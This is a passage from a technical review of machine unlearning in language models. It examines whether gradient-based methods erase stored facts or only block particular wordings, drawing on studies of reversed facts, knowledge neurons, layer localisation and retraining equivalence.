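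Zhang and colleagues tested much higher learning rates in their quantization study. They note that MUSE uses a peak rate of 0.00001, while the original training of Llama 3 8B used 0.0003. They raised the rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 but updated only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. The table gives scores on the Harry Potter books at the usual rate and at the higher one. The last two columns are for models before rounding. An output penalty keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

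| Method | Wording after 4-bit rounding | Questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 17.9 → 0 | 2.9 → 0.3 | 44.2 → 49.3 |
| Gradient ascent, output penalty | 75.6 → 16.4 | 25.1 → 25.3 | 51.9 → 46.5 |
| NPO with a retain term | 66.0 → 0 | 27.4 → 31.2 | 57.0 → 46.1 |
| NPO, output penalty | 70.9 → 16.1 | 22.7 → 37.8 | 50.9 → 49.4 |

The higher rate largely stopped the wording from coming back after rounding, but it removed little of the content. Both NPO models answered questions about the books better than they did at the usual rate, even though they did worse on the retain questions. The gradient difference model could already answer almost none of the questions at the usual rate, and at the higher rate its score on a general trivia test fell from 6.7 to 0.

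These results count against the simplest form of the fifth view, that pushing the same kind of unlearning further always affects the content too. But they don't test that view in isolation, because Zhang and colleagues also changed which weights could be updated and how much the retain loss counted. Scores also vary between runs. The same NPO baseline scores 27.4 on the questions in these results but 13.4 elsewhere in the study.

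Longer training looks more promising. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a 3.8-billion-parameter model on prose about ten famous people from RWKU, then tests it with questions, fill-in-the-blank items and paraphrases of both. Doubling the training from five to ten passes improved forgetting for most of the methods that were trained longer, but slightly reduced performance on related facts. Since the test items differ in form from the training prose, some of the knowledge that survived the shorter runs did so because training stopped early.

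### What a stronger push costs

The main reply to the fifth view is that pushing unlearning further also damages other knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* shows this with gradient ascent alone. At a learning rate of 0.00000003, the model still knew a lot about the ten people. At 0.00000007, it answered only 2.3% of the questions and 4.3% of the fill-in-the-blank items, counting its worst result over the paraphrases. The original model had answered 79% and 91%. So gradient ascent can remove a fact from forms it never trained on, but here it also severely damaged the model's knowledge of other people and its fluency.

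If gradient ascent is pushed further without a retain term, the model collapses, and form dependence disappears only because the model fails on every wording of a question. A retain term delays this damage but does not prevent it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tests models on 200 TOFU questions about the authors to be forgotten and 3,800 about the others. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient difference lowered the overlap with the correct answers by 6.3% on the forget set and 1.5% on the retain set. NPO, which pushed unlearning further, lowered it by 22.9% and 15.8%, so the additional drop was nearly as large on the retain set as on the forget set.

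Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models forgot about as much as smaller ones but kept more of their other abilities, with both MASC and SimNPO. Unlearning strong enough to ruin a small model might therefore leave a large one usable.

### Limits on what ascent can reach

Theory gives further reasons to doubt that pushing harder leads to the retrained model. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, first consider a forget set $F$ chosen at random from the training data. A retrained model has not seen these examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any test set:

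$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\text{Acc}_{F}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2\,e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

If 1,000 forget examples are chosen at random, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Any method that drives accuracy on the forget set well below test accuracy therefore moves away from the retrained model. This argument does not apply to facts about Stephen King, because they are not a random sample. A model retrained without them would do worse on them than on facts about other authors.

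Their second proof allows deliberately chosen forget sets but assumes a much simpler model, logistic regression with an exponential loss and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. The examples fall into groups that share no features with each other, and a group can contain both forget and retain examples. For certain sizes of forget set, gradient difference moves a weight in the opposite direction from retraining.

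Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 100 are to be forgotten. One group has 110 examples, ten of them in the forget set, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Under the paper's formulas, this group's weight is 1.807 in the original model. Retraining without the forget set raises it to 1.813, because the group makes up a slightly larger share of the remaining data. Gradient difference lowers it to 0.606. Its first step already moves the weight away from the retrained value, so even perfect early stopping would leave it no closer to that value than it was in the original model.

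Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested image classifiers against 100 retrained models. Most runs either barely changed the classifier or broke it. Some gradient ascent runs seemed to succeed when there were only ten random images to forget, but finding those runs required knowing the right learning rate and stopping time. The classifier also forgot some images faster than others, so a single stopping time may not suit a whole forget set. If the same is true of facts in a language model, some will still be intact when the unlearning has gone too far on others.

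For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derive where gradient difference ends up. Let $\rho$ now be the weight on the forget term, and let $\kappa$ measure how distinctive a single forget example is, given the retain data. If training converges, the error on that example is

$$e_{\text{unlearned}}=\frac{e_{\text{retrained}}}{1-\rho\kappa}$$

Setting $\rho$ to 0 gives the retrained model, and setting it to −1 gives the original. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the original model's error is two-thirds of the retrained model's. Gradient difference raises the error to twice the retrained model's at $\rho=1$ and four times at $\rho=1.5$, and at $\rho=2$ the loss no longer has a minimum. Any positive $\rho$ pushes the error above the retrained model's, and a larger $\rho$ pushes it further, so matching the retrained model depends on stopping at the right moment.

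Overshooting matters less if the only goal is to remove the fact in every wording. Zhao and colleagues' formulas also imply that, with a single forget example, the outputs for a paraphrase and for every retain example each change in fixed proportion to the change in output for the trained wording. In this simple setting, pushing harder changes the output for the paraphrase more, as the fifth view predicts, but it also changes all the other outputs proportionally more.

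Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a different limit. They consider two linear regression models with more weights than data, trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Gradient ascent on the same forget inputs $X$ then changes the difference between their weights as follows:

$$\Delta\theta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X$$

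Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ is the number of forget examples and $t$ is the number of steps. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies along the forget inputs. If that part grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both stay close to one retrained model. The proof assumes that unlearning uses no retain data and that both models share one retrained model as their target. The theorem does not cover retraining each model in its own order, which would give two targets.

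Experiments on Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters showed a similar dependence on training order, including for NPO and SimNPO. Each model learned to refuse unsafe requests at one of four stages of fine-tuning and was then trained to unlearn the refusals. After one pass of NPO, the average log-probability of refusals in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 2.2 to 3.4 if it had learned them in an earlier stage, but by only 0.7 if it had learned them in the last. The same number of steps therefore has less effect on a recently learned text, so a fixed schedule may stop too early for one model and too late for another.

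### Following two wordings through training

To test whether unlearning stopped too early or only blocked access to facts that remain stored, researchers could measure throughout training how well the model recalls the same facts in the trained wording and in wordings that training never uses. They would also need questions in each of those forms about knowledge the model should keep, so that they could compare models with equal retained ability. If the fifth view is right, recall in the untrained wordings should approach the retrained model's level while scores on the retained knowledge hold steady. If training only blocks one retrieval route, the model should keep recalling the facts in those wordings until other knowledge suffers too. Even if recall fell to the retrained model's level, training could have blocked every tested wording without removing the facts, so researchers would still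 need to check the model's internal states.

None of the studies above makes this comparison in full. Cheng and Amiri track wording and content along a straight line, and *Unlearning That Lasts* compares two training lengths without holding the damage equal between them.

Yu and colleagues come closest. They trained six copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant replies, varying the order in which the copies learned the replies. They then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant replies and tracked the probability of all three. After about five passes, the copies began to diverge. By the tenth, four had lost only the reply targeted by gradient ascent, while in the other two both compliant replies had become less likely than the refusal.

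The experiment concerns how replies are phrased, not how facts are asked for, and it did not match the copies for damage to other abilities. But all six copies were trained on the same data, with the same loss and for the same number of passes. In four of them, further training widened the gap between the two wordings, so stopping too early cannot be the whole explanation.

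## Sixth view: there is no single stored fact to remove

Form dependence would be easy to explain if a model stored the same fact several times. On the sixth view, a model that knows when Stephen King was born holds several partly independent associations, or traces. One might lead from his name to the year, another from the year and other details to his name, and others might belong to particular phrasings. Unlearning weakens the trace that the forget texts use and leaves the rest. "The fact is still there" would then mean that training never targeted the other traces, even if it completely erased the one it did target. (On the third view, by contrast, all wordings lead to the same stored fact.)

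Suppose that King's name adds 3 points to the score of "1947" in each of two wordings. In each, 2.5 points come from a trace that only that wording uses and 0.5 from a trace that both share. Erasing the first wording's own trace leaves the first wording with 0.5 points and the second with all 3. Weakening a route to a single stored fact could give the same scores, so we can't distinguish the two views by the model's answers alone.

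### One fact in two directions

The clearest evidence for separate traces comes from reversed facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. For 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest model gave exactly the right answer to prompts it had not seen in training.

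| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model had not learned the fact even weakly. Given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, and none of twelve statistical tests detected a difference.

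Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" changes what the network retrieves from A, because the loss contains the probability of B given A. Nothing in that loss rewards retrieving A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which training on one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at exactly zero. Chughtai and colleagues add that modern models use one matrix to read a name and another to write it, so the same name has two unrelated internal forms.

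Large models show a similar gap on real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each. They could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so the cause is uncertain. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so a model's training data may state them in only one order.

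Models that learn a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words. This raised accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from near zero to 45% in a version of Google's Gemma, but accuracy fell back to zero when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. They then compared the feed-forward activations from which the model predicts each answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in Gemma a linear classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact.

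This favours two entries over one, but the comparison uses activations from the point where the model is about to write a different word in each direction. Those activations might differ even if both directions had drawn on a common store earlier. Coda-Forno and colleagues also note that their classifier could have missed a nonlinear link between the two.

Separate entries would explain why NPO left nearly all reversed questions about the Challenger disaster answerable.

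### Does each wording have its own trace?

Storing a fact separately for each direction would produce only two traces. Unlearning also fails to carry over between differently worded questions that ask for the same thing in the same direction, so the sixth view also requires separate traces for different wordings.

One argument for this view comes from testing the idea that a handful of feed-forward neurons, called knowledge neurons, hold a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested edits based on this idea in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. After another edit, it named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Niu and colleagues conclude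 that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Using a method similar to those used to locate facts, they also located the difference between "this" and "these" in two neurons, but switching these neurons off reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

The capital example is another failure of reversal. The toothache example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit changed what the network retrieves from the word "toothache", and "tooth pain" triggers a different lookup. It shows that two names for the same thing can have separate entries, but two questions that both contain the name "Stephen King" might still share one.

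Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, compared wordings that keep the same subject. They took several fill-in-the-blank versions of each fact, found the neurons that contributed most to the answer in each version, and measured the overlap:

$$\text{CS}=\frac{\text{neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

If four wordings have five neurons each and only one neuron appears twice, the score is 1/19, or about 0.05. In Llama 3, 77% of facts fell below the chosen threshold under each of three methods of finding the neurons, and these facts had an average score of about 0.03.

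The facts above the threshold averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so even "consistent" facts shared few neurons. Either most facts have largely separate traces, or the methods find only some of the relevant neurons and miss different ones each time. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) warns that a location found with a single query may be inaccurate and recommends using several queries in several languages for each fact.

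A model can also store a fact redundantly without tying the copies to wordings. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons that seem to hold the same fact, so the model can express it if either is active. This kind of redundancy would not explain form dependence, because if the model could use either copy for any wording, training would have to suppress both to block even the trained wording. The sixth view therefore explains form dependence only if how much the model relies on each copy depends on the wording.

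There may be no single stored fact to remove if the model uses additive recall, in which several parts of the network each raise the correct answer's score. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding a point if it is divisible by 2, adding another if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. The program gives 12 a positive score and 4 a negative one, but it has no list of multiples of 6 to delete. If different wordings rely on different contributions, training can remove enough of them to stop the model from answering one wording while it still answers another. But the experiments studied contributions to a single recall within one prompt, and they don't show that each contribution is a separate copy of the fact.

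Studies of whole circuits, the sets of connections behind a response, find that paraphrases share some connections and components. In *Query Circuits* (2025), 66 connections appeared in all the 500-connection circuits for paraphrases of one query and in the average circuit for the task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction and renaming its labels changed many connections, but the overlap in components stayed above 45%. Neither study measured the recall of facts, since the first tested which name completes a sentence and the second used rating tasks. Still, their results fit partial sharing better than complete separation.

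### What correct answers to new wordings imply

One objection to the sixth view is that ordinary models can answer questions in wordings that were not in their training data. If each wording needed its own trace, a model could not answer a new one. Berglund and colleagues' results support this objection. The same model that failed completely on reversed prompts scored 96.7% on new phrasings in the trained direction, so whatever it learned from 30 paraphrases was general enough to work for others.

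A defender of this view can propose a few overlapping traces, each serving a family of similar questions, instead of one trace per wording. The model can then answer a new question because it resembles the questions in one of these families. This version can explain both the successes and the failures, but it is harder to test because a defender can always define the families to fit the results. It also comes close to the third view, because several traces that overlap heavily differ little from one stored fact with several routes to it.

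A model can give some correct answers without keeping any trace of the fact. *UIPE* (2025) compares Llama 2 models that learned only the target facts with models that also learned related ones. After both had unlearned the target facts, the models with related knowledge could still reconstruct them, and forgetting was less effective. A model that has lost King's birth year can work it out if it knows that he turned 50 in 1997. A correct answer reached this way is not evidence that a copy of the fact survived or that unlearning only blocked a route to it.

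### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

The number of traces a fact leaves in a model may depend on how it appeared in training. TOFU's fine-tuning data usually presents each detail about an author in one form. Facts about the famous people in RWKU appeared in pretraining in biographies, interviews, lists and passing remarks, stated in both directions and alongside many related facts. On the sixth view, unlearning should have much less to remove for a TOFU fact. A method that erases the only trace of a TOFU fact could still leave most traces of a fact about Stephen King.

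*PULSE* (2025) notes that TOFU and MUSE test only the unlearning of knowledge from fine-tuning, and that pretrained knowledge may be easier or harder to unlearn. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* reports that pretrained knowledge faded more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge, on average over eight unlearning methods. Both papers study models that handle images and text. Slower fading is what we would expect if pretrained facts were stored as many traces, but they also differ from fine-tuned facts in how often the model has seen them and in how much other knowledge depends on them.

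Training on more wordings does not always make a fact harder to remove. As described under the fourth view, unlearning was more effective for facts learned from several paraphrases, which suggests that varied training may build one general trace instead of many narrow ones. If so, results from TOFU could overstate or understate how well unlearning works on pretrained facts. TOFU's facts may be easier to remove because they have fewer traces, or forgetting them may carry over less well to new wordings because the model never formed a general trace.

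Even within TOFU, some answers are easier to unlearn than others. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, trained a small model, Phi-1.5, for 100 passes and separated the answers it had learned well by pass 20 from those that improved a lot after that. They then unlearned 50 answers of one kind or the other. Gradient ascent lowered extraction strength from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early-learned answers but only to 0.518 for the late-learned ones. For NPO the scores were 0.360 and 0.554. Retain-set scores were also better after unlearning early-learned answers. Liang and Li attribute these differences to better-organised representations. Early-learned answers may also just be easier or more formulaic, and the test didn't measure whether forgetting carried over to other wordings.

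### Rewording prompts after unlearning

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, first published in October 2025, Shah, Hu and Le changed the wording of prompts while keeping the unlearned model fixed. They used facts from the Harry Potter books and facts about US senators, in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Their unlearning methods were GA+KL, which is gradient ascent with an output penalty, and WHP, which trains the model to give generic continuations and is not likelihood-based.

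They wanted to know whether recall depends on how closely a prompt's subject matter connects to the rest of the domain, which they call entanglement. For each domain they built a network of people, places and things, linking those that appear together in the source texts. They then chose a set $R$ of central figures, the anchors, and scored each prompt $x$ by

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,R)}$$

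$N_x$ is the set of entities that the prompt names, freq is how often it names each one, and hops is the number of links to the nearest anchor. A prompt that names Harry Potter and two characters one link away from an anchor, once each, scores 1 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.7. The score is computed from the prompt and the source texts and doesn't measure anything inside the model.

Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores produced more correct recall (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After WHP the correlation was weaker but still positive, and after GA+KL it was negative (−0.14 to −0.25). To test whether the score affects recall, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts in each domain. They accepted a rewrite only if the score moved as intended and the rewrite passed an automatic check that its meaning was the same. The table shows average factual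 recall before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | GA+KL | WHP |
|---|---|---|
| High score lowered | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.12 |
| Low score raised | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.11 → 0.69 |

The third and sixth views can both explain the GA+KL result. On the third view, the stored fact stayed the same, and rewording moved the prompt from a blocked route to an open one, or the reverse. On the sixth, the new wording drew on a trace that training had damaged less, or more. The weights did not change between the two prompts, so the experiment shows only that the unlearned model's recall depends on wording, which both views already assume. Shah and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which gradient ascent repeatedly changes the weights that highly connected facts share and so disrupts the facts themselves. But if the model had lost those facts, rewording should not have raised recall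 to 0.62.

The rewrites also changed more than phrasing. One turned a sentence naming Clinton, Obama, Biden and Kerry as co-sponsors of climate legislation into "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation." A vaguer prompt may be easier to continue with something true. Under the published instructions, the judging models estimate what percentage of a response is factual without being given a correct answer, so a high score need not mean that the model being judged recalled the particular fact. Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because lowering the score had the opposite effect under WHP.

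Two other results don't fit the proposed role of entanglement. Before rewriting, recall under GA+KL was higher for high-scoring prompts than for low-scoring ones, although the overall correlation was negative. Prompts that appealed to authority, such as "As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm", had the highest average scores but raised recall under GA+KL by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and domain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that wording affects recall after unlearning than that the entanglement score explains this effect.

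### One change or many

The views disagree about whether one small change can remove a fact in every wording. If all wordings that ask for King's birth year use the same stored association, damaging it should stop the model from answering any of them, including wordings not used to choose the change. If they use separate traces, each needs its own change, and the total change and the side effects should grow with the number of wordings. The test must only use wordings that go from King to the year, because even someone who believes in a single store can accept that the reversed fact is stored separately.

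The linear model from the fourth view, again with a fall of 10 in each wording's log-probability, shows how different the totals could be.

| Number of wordings | Length of change, alignment 0.2 | Length of change, no shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 21.9 | 100 |

With completely separate traces, the length grows without limit.

Chen and colleagues ran a rough version of this test by zeroing the weights of the neurons they had found, either for one wording of the fact or for all wordings. The table gives their results for Llama 3. Higher scores mean more successful erasure in the first two columns of numbers and better-preserved answers in the third. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

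| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More overlap | One wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| More overlap | All wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Little overlap | One wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Little overlap | All wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For facts with little overlap, erasing one wording's neurons hardly affected the other wordings, and making the erasure work on those too seriously damaged the model, as the sixth view predicts. For facts with more overlap, erasing one wording's neurons worked about as well on the others, as expected if the wordings share a common store. GPT-2 and Llama 2 showed the same contrast. Each view may therefore be right about some facts, although by this measure the sixth would be right about most of those in Llama 3.

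But erasure succeeded only about a third of the time even on the wording it targeted, so the neurons were at best part of what the model used. Erasing the neurons for all wordings also removes many more neurons, and some of the damage may come from the number alone. A different kind of small change might still affect every wording. The lookup edit by Meng and colleagues carried over to nearly all paraphrases, which suggests that the model processes those wordings through a common point. However, the edit may have outweighed the old answer without removing any of it.

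## Where in the network the change lands

Erasing a fact should change the place where the network looks it up, which for King's birth year means the early and middle feed-forward layers at the tokens of his name. Blocking the answer only requires a change close to the output. Studies of whether unlearning erases facts or blocks answers seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues compared unlearning objectives by their gradients and found that gradient ascent had its largest effects in the shallow layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) found internal states almost unchanged through the early and middle layers and clearly different only in the late ones. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that gradients surge in the last two layers, but that training only those layers unlearns poorly.

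### Four ways to locate a change

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up four measures: the size of the gradient, the distance the weights move, the difference in internal states, and the causal effect on the answer. A toy network with two weights shows how much these can differ. An early weight $a=1$ supplies King's birth year, and a late weight $b=3$ turns it into a score for "1947", so the score is $ab=3$.

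The gradient of the score is 3 for the early weight and 1 for the late one. One plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 therefore lowers $a$ to 0.4 and $b$ to 2.8, and the score falls to 1.12. The early weight has moved three times as far as the late one. However, the change looks larger late in the network when measured by internal states, because the early signal has dropped by only 0.6 and the final score by 1.88. Restoring one weight at a time again points to the early weight, since restoring it brings the score back to 2.8, while restoring the late weight brings it only to 1.2.

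The first two measures can also disagree under AdamW, which makes step sizes more similar across weights. Two weights might both fall by 0.4 even though the gradient for one is three times as large as for the other. In any case, differences in internal states tend to be largest near the output, because each layer passes its changes on to the next.

### Large gradients at both ends

For gradient ascent on the forget set, the measure that Wang and colleagues use reduces to the squared length of the gradient in a group of layers, with a minus sign. Guo and colleagues add up absolute values instead. With $L$ for the ordinary loss and $\theta_l$ for the weights in layer or group $l$, the two quantities are

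$$e_l=-\|\nabla_{\theta_l}L\|_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad K_l=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_{\theta_l}L\|_1\big]$$

Summing a layer's squared gradients can rank layers differently from summing their absolute values. A layer with 100 weights whose gradients are all 0.1 has a squared sum of 1 and an absolute sum of 10. A layer where only one weight has a nonzero gradient, of 2, has a squared sum of 4 and an absolute sum of 2. The squared sum predicts how much a layer contributes to forgetting when training takes plain gradient steps, while the absolute sum predicts the contribution when every weight moves by the same amount, which is closer to what AdamW does.

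The studies also group layers differently. On a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU, Wang and colleagues combined layers 1 to 11, layers 12 to 22 and the remaining layers, so a surge confined to the last two layers could be hidden in the third group's result. They also found a large effect in the output matrix, which they counted separately, and almost none in the input embeddings. Findings that place the change in the shallow layers and findings that place it in the last layers can therefore both be right.

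Neither result shows where the fact is stored. The large effect in the output matrix is a reason for caution, since Hong and colleagues found that this matrix hardly changed during unlearning (though few matrices change much at common learning rates). The shallow layers include those that look up facts, but under gradient ascent the harm to the retain set was also concentrated there. That looks more like damage to processing that all texts share than removal of knowledge about particular authors.

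Guo and colleagues suspected that the surge in the last two layers reflects those layers' role in producing output, and they left the blocks containing them out of their own method, KUnBR. KUnBR tests location more directly than a gradient can. It first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then copies a block of neighbouring layers from the unlearned model into the original, freezes everything else and continues unlearning there. The frozen layers cannot learn to filter the answer, so the copied block has to change. KUnBR then returns the block to the unlearned model.

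Re-inserting only blocks near the output did not significantly lower accuracy on the forget set. Re-inserting blocks near the input lowered it slightly, and re-inserting blocks chosen by gradient size lowered it most. On questions about invented people's birth years, ordinary gradient difference lowered a Llama 3 model's multiple-choice accuracy from 99.3% to 64.9%, while re-insertion lowered it to 36.9% (chance is 25%). On WMDP questions, the two methods gave almost equal accuracy, at 30.5% and 29.2%.

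By default, the method trains three quarters of the network: it divides the 32 layers into eight blocks, leaves out the last and trains six of the other seven. The experiment shows that the last layers are not enough, but it barely narrows down which of the others matter.

That still counts against the simplest account of blocked output, because if unlearning normally worked by adjusting the final layers, training those layers alone should be enough. It also supports the suspicion, raised by the stitching results under the third view, that late coefficients change mainly because their input from earlier layers changes. Cheng and colleagues traced hard-to-unlearn TOFU answers to paths near the output, which supports the same conclusion. Averaged over four methods, their hard forget sets scored 14.1 points lower for forgetting than the standard set, and their easy sets scored 3.3 points higher.

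### Late differences in internal states

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught models the facts in one language, unlearned two of TOFU's 200 authors in the same language or another, and asked questions in all five languages. Their main method was DPO with refusals, which is not likelihood-based, but they report the same broad patterns of transfer between languages for gradient ascent and NPO.

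To locate the change, Xiang and colleagues compared the state at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. In a Qwen model, the two states pointed in nearly the same direction until the later layers. The researchers infer that unlearning acts mainly where the model turns a shared representation into words of a particular language.

This inference is weaker because they measured the state at the last position. The model looks up an author's details at the author's name, and attention carries the result to the last position only in the upper layers. Even if unlearning had completely erased the lookup, the state at the last position would look normal until those layers. Both erasure and blocking therefore predict a late difference there. Comparing the states at the name would better distinguish erasure from blocking.

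Cosine similarity can also miss a real change. Internal states in a transformer share a large common component, and Xiang and colleagues found high similarity even between the states for unrelated questions. If the common part has length 10 and the part specific to a question has length 1, turning the specific part by 90 degrees leaves nothing of its old direction, but the cosine similarity between the old and new states is still 0.99.

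Their second analysis supports the same conclusion. Principal component analysis subtracts the average state and plots the states along the directions in which they vary most. For Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10. For English questions, they often stayed in the same broad cluster, but the two states for any one question were still far apart. So unlearning changed the states in the early layers too, although neither analysis shows whether the difference concerns the fact.

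The answers are also hard to explain if unlearning changes only the late layers. A model taught in Turkish answered 99% of the Turkish questions about the forgotten authors but only 11% of the English ones. Unlearning on the English questions still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, while answers about the retained authors hardly changed. The training must therefore have changed something that both languages use, rather than only how the model writes English.

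The transfer was strongest between languages that share a script. An author's name is presumably spelled the same way in English and Turkish but not in Chinese, and unlearning on Chinese questions lowered the Turkish score by only 17 points. This pattern would fit a change in how the network responds to the name. But transfer was often weak. A model taught in English answered 93% of the English questions. Unlearning in Turkish lowered that score by 16 points, and unlearning in Chinese lowered it by 7. A fact can therefore survive unlearning done in another language, as it can when the wording changes in other ways.

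### Weight changes when the location is known

In an ordinary model nobody knows which weights hold a fact, so researchers cannot check whether unlearning changed the right ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the weights in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three the retain set.

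After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much it had changed, by whether the change reversed what the weight had learned, or by similar criteria. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scored higher than one from outside them. This probability would be 1 if the method targeted the forget groups perfectly and 0.5 if it changed weights indiscriminately. For SimNPO, it was 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, even though they used whichever criterion suited each method best.

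SimNPO also suppressed the addresses nearly as well as an "oracle" that applied plain gradient difference to only the weights assigned to the forget groups, which scored 0.915. The oracle produced better outputs on the retain set and did less damage to general ability. A likelihood-based method can evidently make a model stop giving a fact without singling out the weights that store it. SimNPO did change those weights, but only about as much as all the others.

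The experiment provides little evidence about the role of particular layers, because the assigned weights were scattered over nearly the whole network. Only the last two layers, the input embeddings and the normalization layers were exempt. Moreover, facts learned in ordinary training are not confined to an assigned set of weights. The oracle's task was also easier than it seems, because the forget and retain sets always covered different kinds of detail. For example, a method that suppressed everyone's email address would not lose points on a retain set of phone numbers.

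### Training only the lookup layers

If unlearning depends on wording because training changes the wrong part of the network, restricting the change to the right part should make the unlearning carry over to other wordings. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on two Gemma models and Llama 3, using the sports of 1,567 athletes and a set of general facts called CounterFact. (This is a different Guo from the one behind KUnBR.)

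For the athletes, they trained classifiers on the internal states after each layer and selected the layers where accuracy at identifying the sport rose rapidly. CounterFact has too many different answers for this method, so there they first identified the parts that directly raise the answer's score, then the feed-forward layers that contribute most through those parts. They trained only these lookup layers and compared the result with training the whole model, randomly chosen parts, and parts selected by how much they affect the output, for example by causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues. Most of the selections had the same number of weights, so differences among those cannot come from training fewer weights.

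The main experiments replaced a fact with a false one, for instance by changing a basketball player's sport to baseball. Training used a single sentence form, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than any others, by more than 40 points averaged over the three models, and chose the original sport least often. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers generalized best to paraphrases and multiple choice, and it affected similar facts about other subjects less.

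The advantage nearly disappeared when the task was to move every player of one sport to golf. Changing "basketball" to "golf" wherever it occurs would satisfy that request and need not involve any athlete's name.

Guo and colleagues also examined where changes land when they are not confined to the lookup layers. Instead of adjusting weights, they learned which ones to set to zero to meet the training objective. This removed a larger share of the extraction parts than of the lookup layers, both when location was unrestricted and when parts were chosen by their effect on the output. Setting weights to zero is not the same as gradient training, but the result matches the pattern in Ye and colleagues' Llama 3 scores, which looked most like a change in extraction or late promotion.

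This is the strongest causal test of location available, but it has a large limitation. The training teaches a false answer, which, as in the edits by Meng and colleagues, may only outweigh the true one. The study also includes an unlearning task, but its loss is based on $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. This loss pushes in proportion to $p$, so the push is strongest on a confident answer and fades as the answer becomes unlikely, whereas gradient ascent pushes harder as the answer becomes less likely. Guo and colleagues chose this loss because gradient ascent drives the answer far below the probability it would have in a model that had never learned the fact. Their results therefore support the claim that location matters for training in general, but they apply to gradient ascent and NPO only by analogy.

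### Redirecting the name

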